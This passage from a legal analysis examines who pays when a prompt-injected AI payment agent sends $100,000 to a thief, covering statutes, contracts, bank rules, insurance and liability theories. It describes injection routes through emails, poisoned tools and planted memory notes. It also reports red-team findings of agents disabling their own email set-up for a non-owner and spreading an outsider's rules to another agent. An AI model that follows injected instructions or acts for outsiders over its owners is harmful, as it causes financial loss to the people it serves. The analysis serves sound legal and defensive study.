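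None of the study's scenarios involves a hijacked agent. In the closest one, an AI told to fix a restaurant's slow website deletes a neighbouring shop's data without being prompted to. In another, an unknown scammer uses a cloned voice to trick a man into sending $100,000. Participants could not assign any fault to the scammer, so the study does not show how jurors would divide fault between an attacker and a careless company. The participants also all had university degrees and decided alone after reading a paragraph, whereas a real jury hears evidence and deliberates.

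Learning the financial consequences changed few answers. Only 10 of 258 crossed a threshold that affected the payment, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant reduced a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to allow recovery, and gave essentially the same explanation as before.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026, requires courts to allocate fault between developers and deployers of AI according to their relative fault. The law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, but Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* notes that this start date depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules by then.

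The rule covers only lawsuits over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced, brought under the state's anti-discrimination laws. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to. The law creates no new joint and several liability, and its section on dividing fault does not mention outside attackers.

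The accounting client could not use the new rule, because a payment to a thief is not discrimination. The rule might apply if hidden text in a document led a hiring system to reject applicants of one race. In that case, the court would use it to divide fault between the developer and the deployer, but would have to look to other law for any share belonging to whoever wrote the hidden text.

### How contracts move the loss

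A contract can change the result more than the jury's percentages do. Suppose the accounting service's contract with its client limits the service's liability to one year's fees, which are $12,000. If the limit is valid and covers negligence, the client can recover at most $12,000 from the service, whether the service's share of the fault is 30% or 80%. American courts usually enforce such limits between businesses, though many refuse in cases of fraud or gross negligence. In the UK, a business that relies on its standard terms to limit liability for negligence must show that the limit is reasonable.

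The service would face a similar limit if it tried to recover money from the developer. In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic limited liability, with some exceptions, to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. They also excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. If the service had spent $8,000 on the model in that time, it could recover little more than that, even if the model's weakness had contributed to a much larger loss. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. The limits do not normally bind the client, who never agreed to the developer's terms.

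Free software usually offers even less. Many free connectors come with the MIT License, a short standard permission to use and copy software. It provides the software "as is", "without warranty of any kind". A service that connects such software to clients' bank accounts therefore has little chance of recovering losses from the software's author under the licence, though the licence would not protect an author who deliberately stole clients' money.

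An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. The indemnities that OpenAI and Anthropic offered business customers in 2025 mainly concerned intellectual property, such as a claim that the model's output infringed copyright, and would not cover a stolen payment. Customers also agreed to indemnify the developers for certain claims arising from their use of the service. If the accounting service had promised to cover a claim like the client's, the developer could pay its $10,000 share and then demand reimbursement from the accounting service. Texas law expressly gives such contractual rights priority over its rules on dividing fault.

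Colorado's new law takes the opposite approach within its narrow field. It generally voids any clause that protects a developer or deployer from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination, though both may still buy insurance. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that these liability provisions may encourage companies to keep safeguards the law no longer requires.

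In security clauses, suppliers often promise to take reasonable steps to protect their own systems and to give prompt notice of a break-in. If an attacker hijacks an agent with a hidden instruction, the supplier may not have breached either promise, because the attacker never entered its systems. A promise to block every injected instruction would be more useful, but a careful supplier is unlikely to make it. Mick McNeil, whose company sells banks software for controlling agents, said in an interview that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI's CEO says no agent platform can stop every hijacking*).

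A deployer could instead ask for promises that a supplier can keep. The developer might agree to announce model changes, preserve its logs for a year, and keep a model version available for reruns if a payment it made is disputed. The connector's supplier might agree to announce every change to a tool's description.

### Payment rules

The client may first ask the bank for a refund. For business payments in the United States, the main rules are in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted. A bank must normally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. But if the bank and the customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the payment can count as the customer's own even though nobody authorised it.

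The customer can avoid that result by proving that the fraudster neither acted through people the customer had entrusted with payments nor obtained access from a source the customer controlled. This would be difficult in the accounting case, because the agent sent the order using valid access the client had given the service. The bank could argue that the order was genuine and came from the client's own representative. The receiving bank could usually rely on the account number unless it knew that the name did not match.

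American consumers have more protection. Under the federal Regulation E, a consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised electronic transfer can often limit the loss to $50. This protection generally does not apply if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made the transfer. An AI agent is not a person in law, so it is unclear how that exception applies to a consumer who lets one use a bank account. The bank could argue that the consumer had allowed the agent to pay, while the consumer could argue that the attacker made the transfer, using the agent as a tool.

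Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many people who were tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks normally split the cost equally. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses. Its rules assume that a fraudster deceived the payer, and it is uncertain whether they also apply when a fraudster deceives the payer's AI agent.

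Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether a recipient's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it does not. A customer who goes ahead after a clear warning may lose the right to a refund from the bank. The deployer therefore needs to make sure a warning stops the agent or reaches an employee.

If the hidden instruction had replaced a real supplier's account number, the supplier's bill would also remain unpaid, and it could still demand its money. Texas courts have not settled who bears the loss in such disputes, according to Vinson & Elkins' *Who's to Blame?*. In March 2024 a federal court in Houston rejected a fraud victim's attempt to recover misdirected money from the other party to its contract. At least one other Texas court has placed the loss on the party best able to prevent the impersonation through reasonable care.

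That approach can put the whole loss on one party. The law firm Andrews Myers describes a ruling against Prosper Florida, whose hacked email system had enabled a payment fraud. The court found Prosper Florida most at fault. In the accounting case, the service would be the obvious party to bear the loss, because the supplier had no control over how the agent checked account numbers.

### What insurance may cover

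The service's professional liability insurance, which covers claims that a firm did its work carelessly, is the policy most likely to cover the client's lawsuit. Its limit may be much higher than the service could pay from its own funds. But in 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted wording for professional and directors' liability policies that excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI. If the service's policy contained such wording, the service might have to pay the judgment itself.

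Another set of exclusions has received more attention but would matter less here. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. This insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and some other harms such as defamation, so it usually would not cover a purely financial loss anyway. The exclusions would matter more if a hijacked agent had injured someone.

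Crime insurance covers theft and some kinds of fraud, but its wording is often a poor fit for losses caused by a hijacked agent. Cover for "social engineering" usually applies only if a fraudster deceived an employee, and no employee read the hidden instruction. Cover for fraudulent transfers often applies only if a stranger sent the bank an order while posing as the policyholder, but here the order came from the service's own agent. Computer-fraud cover may be the closest fit, although courts disagree about how directly a computer must cause the loss.

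In *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company*, criminals used a phone call and an email to persuade an oil company to change a supplier's bank details. The company checked the request badly and then paid genuine invoices into the criminals' account. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2016 that the company's computer-fraud cover did not apply, because the email was only an incidental part of a scheme that ended in authorised payments. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), the Second Circuit ruled that computer-fraud cover did apply to a company's loss of about $4.8 million. The fraudsters had used code to make their emails appear to come from the company's president.

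The accounting service could argue that its loss was more direct than Apache's, because the email acted on the software that made the payment, with no human decision in between. The insurer could answer that the service had authorised the agent to make payments. The reruns would help show that the email had caused the loss, but the court would still have to interpret the policy.

Cyber insurance typically covers investigation costs, data recovery and claims over leaked information, so it would suit an incident like EchoLeak better than a stolen payment, though many policies add limited cover for payment fraud. Some insurers have clarified how their policies treat AI. In 2024 the insurer Coalition began offering an addition to its cyber policies that covers certain security failures caused by AI and fraudulent payment instructions sent with deepfakes. A buyer would still need to check whether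 the policy's definition of a security failure includes an agent misusing valid access.

A few companies sell insurance written for AI. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. A successful prompt injection might not count as worse than expected if tests had already shown that the model sometimes fails to resist them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched that year, combines insurance for agents with a security standard and audits.

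Insurers have little loss history to help them price coverage for AI agents, and a developer's update can suddenly change the risk. One weakness in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once, whereas a fire usually affects only a few buildings.

An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever else was responsible. If the client's crime insurer paid the $100,000, it could sue the service in the client's place. If the service's insurer paid instead and then sued the developer under the service's contract with the developer, the same limit of one year's fees would apply.

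## Arguments about who should bear the loss

In the accounting case, almost any party could bear most of the $100,000 loss under existing law, contracts and insurance, sometimes for reasons unrelated to who could have prevented the payment. Legal scholars disagree about who *should* bear such a loss. According to Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the purposes of liability are to compensate people whom agents harm and to give the companies that build and run agents a reason to be careful. A liability rule can serve one of these purposes well and the other badly.

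There are also many parties who could bear the loss. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents. One agent disabled its email set-up to protect a secret for someone who was not its owner. The paper lists five parties who might be responsible, but does not choose between them: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not set access controls, the programmers who gave the agent unrestricted access to its computer, and the company that trained the model.

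### The cheapest cost avoider

Many of the arguments rely on the idea, from the economics of accidents, that the loss should fall on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) looked for the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result.

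*A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024), for example, applies the idea to AI. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, one attraction of this approach is that the opacity of AI models matters less, because the aim is to reduce the cost of accidents rather than to explain every output.

The cheapest cost avoider depends on how the attacker got in.

| Incident | Cheap precaution | Who can take it | What could change the answer |
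|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen payment: a hidden instruction in an email | An employee approves new recipients | The accounting service | The developer sells a complete payment agent and could require approval by default |
| Poisoned tool: a thief takes over the connector's publishing account | Strong login security | The connector's supplier | The supplier is itself dishonest, or cannot pay |
| Poisoned memory: an email plants an account number in the agent's notes | Record the source of each note, and never take payment details from a stranger's text | Whoever designed the memory software | The service built that software itself |

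For the stolen payment, the answer also depends on how many customers the developer has. In the earlier invented figures, approval for new recipients cost the service $1,500 a year and cut the yearly chance of losing $100,000 from 4% to 1%. Suppose the developer could achieve the same reduction for every customer with a filter that costs $5 million a year. Approval is far cheaper for one service, but for 10,000 similar services it would cost $15 million a year, making the developer the cheapest cost avoider. With the filter running, approval might save each service only $750 a year, less than it costs. But nobody knows how well such a filter would work against attackers who adapt to it.

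To catch a poisoned tool, every customer would have to inspect every new version, whereas the supplier only has to protect one publishing account. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes it the agent's job to reject false results from tools, but an agent can do that only if it has something to compare them with. If the connector changes the account number on a genuine invoice, the agent needs a second source, such as a list of suppliers' known accounts.

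Poisoned memory can also mislead the employee who approves the payment, because the notes may list the stranger as one of the client's usual payees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticises current law for exposing the person who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the memory system that caused the error. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, an outsider got an agent to store a link to a "constitution", a set of rules that the outsider could edit later. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. An owner who checked the document once might have found nothing wrong, but the memory software could have been designed not to treat an outsider's document as instructions.

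Putting the whole loss on the cheapest cost avoider can weaken prevention when several parties can reduce the risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that any party that bears none of the loss has less reason to invest in preventing it.

### Placing the loss on the deployer

People who act through human agents already bear much of the risk of doing so. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Paula Dalley's view that someone who chooses to do business through an agent "must bear the *foreseeable* consequences created by that choice". For AI, *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* similarly gives the end user final responsibility for using the whole chain of services.

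The accounting service chose the agent's task and permissions, profits from its work, and is the party the client can find. If it had to pay for every theft, it would also have a reason to consider limiting its use of the agent, for example by letting it pay only small bills. A negligence rule may not have that effect, because someone who takes reasonable care can keep increasing a risky activity while other people bear the remaining harm (Herbosch, 2025, *Liability for AI Agents*).

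Deployers may be unable to recognise a weakness in the model, or to repair one they find. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, give this as a reason for holding the provider liable instead. Herbosch also opposes strict liability for deployers and argues that their duty of care should increase with what they know about the agent. A deployer such as a small accounting firm may also be easy to find but might not have $100,000 to cover the loss.

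This is a good objection to making the service pay for every failure of the model, but not to making it pay for losses that its own permission settings could have prevented.

### Placing the loss on the developer

Only the developer can retrain the model, and it can spread the cost of accidents across all its customers. In Axios, Anat Lior says frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share.

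Herbosch argues that developers should be strictly liable, with two exceptions. The first is harm that results from a deployer's informed and voluntary choice. The second is harm from AI that greatly benefits people who do not pay for it, such as self-driving cars that make the roads safer for everyone. In the second case, Herbosch suggests that society should share the cost through compulsory insurance or public subsidies.

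The main argument for strict liability is that some victims cannot protect themselves. Herbosch gives the example of a patient whose doctor relies on an AI agent to read a scan. The patient may not even know about the agent, so leaving the patient to bear the loss would not prevent any mistakes. The accounting client is in much the same position. Under a negligence rule, the client would bear the loss if both the developer and the service had taken reasonable care. Herbosch also criticizes current product-liability law for not covering purely financial losses like the client's.

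The service could still bear the loss under the exception for informed choices. If the developer had clearly warned that hidden instructions might trigger payments, and the service had allowed unlimited payments anyway, the service would probably be mainly responsible under Herbosch's approach. In that situation, the approach differs little from placing the loss on the deployer.

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities so dangerous that the law imposes strict liability, making people pay for harm even when they are careful. The comparison is stronger for a model that could help cause a disaster than for one that pays invoices. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

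Gabison and Xian also give the developer's side, which is that a developer cannot predict how customers will use its model and so cannot estimate its potential losses. They suggest that courts and legislators should first clarify who has which rights, and that developers and users can then divide the risk by contract. But the client would have no say in that contract, so it would need a right to payment that the developer and user could not bargain away.

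An attacker also makes safer design harder. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that designing a product to prevent users' mistakes is often efficient, because one change spares every user from constant care. Designing against malicious users is often inefficient, because they can adapt and could avoid the harm simply by behaving well. This argument only partly applies to prompt injection, because the attacker does adapt, but making the attacker liable achieves little if nobody can find them. The developer or the deployer may therefore be the cheapest cost avoider among the parties a court can reach.

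Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, warns that the threat of lawsuits may also make frontier developers less willing to investigate and disclose new risks. That would seriously hurt deployers, who need developers' test results to decide what to allow an agent to do. Herbosch expects the opposite, since under strict liability a developer could reduce its own share of liability by informing deployers. Both could be right, since a developer might publish more warnings about weaknesses it already knows while looking less hard for new ones.

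### Dividing the loss by control

Kolt would divide liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. These criteria can point to different parties. A volunteer who maintains the email connector might have been able to prevent a poisoned update but could not repay $100,000, while the developer could easily pay but might have had no control over the connector.

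The Frontier Model Forum also divides responsibility by control, but it is dividing security work, not compensation. Its members are developers, so they have an interest in giving other parties much of that work. Its brief lists tool providers among the responsible parties and describes what they supply, but it sets out what should be done only for developers and deployers. This omission matters if a connector causes the loss.

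Yao offers a more detailed method for courts, based on how the person and the agent interacted. It distinguishes three situations:

- **Pure tool use:** a person controls each step. Ordinary product law applies.
- **Collaboration:** a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and a person acts on it. Liability depends on who controlled the harmful step and what each side knew.
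- **Autonomous drift:** the agent replaces the person's goal with another. The developer is strictly liable for a defective design, and the user does not answer for what the agent did.

To classify a harmful step, a court would use the agent's log to answer four questions. The table applies them to the stolen payment.

| Yao's question | Answer in the accounting case |
|---|---|
| Had a person set an overall goal? | Yes, to pay the clients' bills |
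| Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? | Disputed |
| Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions? | Yes, the agent could pay anyone |
| Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? | Yes, it sent $100,000 to a new recipient |

The disputed answer could decide who pays. If the hidden text gave the stranger's account as the one for paying a genuine-looking invoice, the log would show an agent paying a bill. Under Yao's method, this would count as collaboration, and the service could be liable because it had set the permissions. If the text instead instructed the agent to abandon the bills and empty the client's account, the log would show a new goal. That looks like autonomous drift, which would make the developer strictly liable. The attacker's wording could therefore shift the loss from one company to the other,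 even though the model's weakness and the service's permissions were the same.

None of Yao's four example cases involves an outside attacker, and the definition of drift assumes the agent changed its own goals. A court would also need to ask whose text supplied the goal or the account number.

*Operational Agency* (2026), which concerns copyright, gives more weight to the attacker's role. It accepts that a user's malicious prompt may relieve the developer of liability, but says the developer may still share liability if its system was too easy to exploit. A similar approach to hijacked agents would let a court consider the attack, the model and the permissions together.

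Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard is more useful in the accounting case than the classification. To meet it, the company that builds an agent must do four things:

1. Make the agent obtain confirmation before any high-risk action.
2. Show users how certain the agent is and where its information came from.
3. Have the agent check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
4. Keep logs that nobody can alter without leaving evidence.

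A court can check whether these features existed without explaining the model's behaviour. Requiring confirmation could have stopped the payment whether the court called that behaviour collaboration or drift. Most of these duties would fall on the service, because the developer supplied only the model and the service built the agent around it. If the developer had supplied a ready-made payment agent, they would fall on the developer.

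Confirmation requests help only if people read them, and developers may add them mainly to shift the blame to whoever approves the action. Herbosch warns more generally against giving developers a reason to highlight deployers' carelessness instead of reducing harm. A court should therefore ask whether the confirmation request gave the employee a fair chance to notice the problem.

### Paying the victim first

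Some scholars favor compensating the victim quickly and settling fault later, if at all. Yao cites proposals for compulsory insurance and guarantee funds, including one by Kull and Torga (2024). Under such a scheme, the client would receive $100,000 without having to prove which company was careless. The fund could then take over the client's claim and sue the service, the developer or the supplier. It could pay for experts and reruns that a single client could not afford, and it would bear the risk that nobody finds the attacker.

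Companies may take less care when somebody else pays for their losses. Suppose a fund covers the losses of accounting services and charges every service the same fee. Half of the services require approval for new recipients and have a 1% yearly chance of losing $100,000. The other half don't require approval and have a 4% yearly chance of losing the same amount. To cover the expected losses, the fund must charge each service $2,500 a year.

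| Yearly cost (all figures invented) | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Same fee for everyone | $4,000 ($1,500 for approval, $2,500 fee) | $2,500 |
| Fee based on risk | $2,500 ($1,500 for approval, $1,000 fee) | $4,000 |

A service saves $1,500 by dropping its approval process if it pays a flat fee, but saves the same amount by adding one if the fee is based on risk. Yao suggests that insurers could charge less for agents that meet the Reasonable Agent standard. According to Jotwell, Sharkey expects insurers to help by collecting information about risks across all their policyholders.

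Suing careless companies afterwards would also preserve their reason to take care, but only if the fund actually sued them. A fund that paid every claim without investigating could also attract false claims from people who had moved the money themselves.

### Missing logs and the hacking excuse

Dividing the loss by control and recovering it after a payout both depend on evidence, which is often held by a company that might have to pay. A careless company may therefore prefer to keep poor records. The next table gives invented figures for what a company could expect to pay on a $100,000 claim. Without logs, the court cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, so both have a 40% chance of losing. In the last column, the court presumes fault when a company has kept no logs.

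| Company | Good logs | No logs, ordinary rules | No logs, fault presumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $10,000 | $40,000 | $95,000 |
| Careless | $90,000 | $40,000 | $95,000 |

Under ordinary rules, the careless company saves $50,000 by keeping no logs. The presumption removes that advantage, and both companies do better with logs.

Yao proposes that when logs are missing or selective, a court could infer that the missing records would have hurt the case of the party that controlled them, or require that party to disprove its fault. Herbosch expects that shifting the burden of proof would encourage careful logging, and suggests as an alternative that courts treat logging as part of the duty of care. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes holding the agent's provider responsible for failing to keep required logs, so that neither side can exploit uncertainty.

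A presumption is a sensible response, but it should apply only to the party that controlled the missing record. The service could have saved the agent's context, for example, but not the developer's training data. The company also needs to know in advance what to keep and for how long, particularly because complete traces contain clients' private information. The Forum's advice that deployers keep audit logs "where appropriate" is too vague for this purpose.

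The company should also be able to rebut the presumption. An attacker may have deleted the logs, although that excuse is weaker if the company could easily have stored copies elsewhere. A missing log is better evidence about the events it would have recorded than about whether the model was defective, so it should not make the company liable for a fault that only the developer could have caused.

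"It was hacked" can be a convenient excuse even when the logs are complete. In the earlier hypothetical division of fault, counting the attacker's share cut what the service owed from $60,000 to $30,000. A developer might also prefer to blame an attack, because other customers could bring claims if it admitted a fault in the model. Hostile emails are common enough that a company may find one in the mailbox to blame after almost any wrong payment.

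A court could require a company that blames an attack to produce the hostile text, show from independent mail records when it arrived, and rerun the agent with and without it. If the company destroyed the records needed for those tests, it should not benefit from the doubt this creates. Even a proven attack should not excuse the company from a duty to guard against attacks of that kind. These rules would make the excuse harder to abuse while leaving it available to a company that had taken good precautions.

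### Blaming the agent itself

Some scholars have proposed making AI agents legal persons, so that victims could sue them directly. Herbosch points out that such an agent would need legal capacity, property of its own and a human representative. Somebody would have to supply the property. If the service supplied it and the client could claim only against the agent, the service would in effect cap its own liability. For example, if the service put $10,000 into the agent's account and the client lost $100,000, the client would bear the other $90,000.

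Treating the AI agent as independent can also reward companies for not controlling it. Under agency law, a principal is less likely to be liable for a more autonomous agent. Kolt quotes a warning that companies running AI programs could therefore escape liability by failing to control them. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) similarly predicts that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does.

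Describing the agent's behaviour still helps to find the cause. Knowing that the agent followed an instruction in a stranger's email helps the developer decide what to fix in the model and the service decide which permission to restrict. *Operational Agency* uses the idea of an AI system's agency in this limited way, as a legal fiction for tracing human fault. Blaming the agent adds nothing to this explanation and does not compensate the client.
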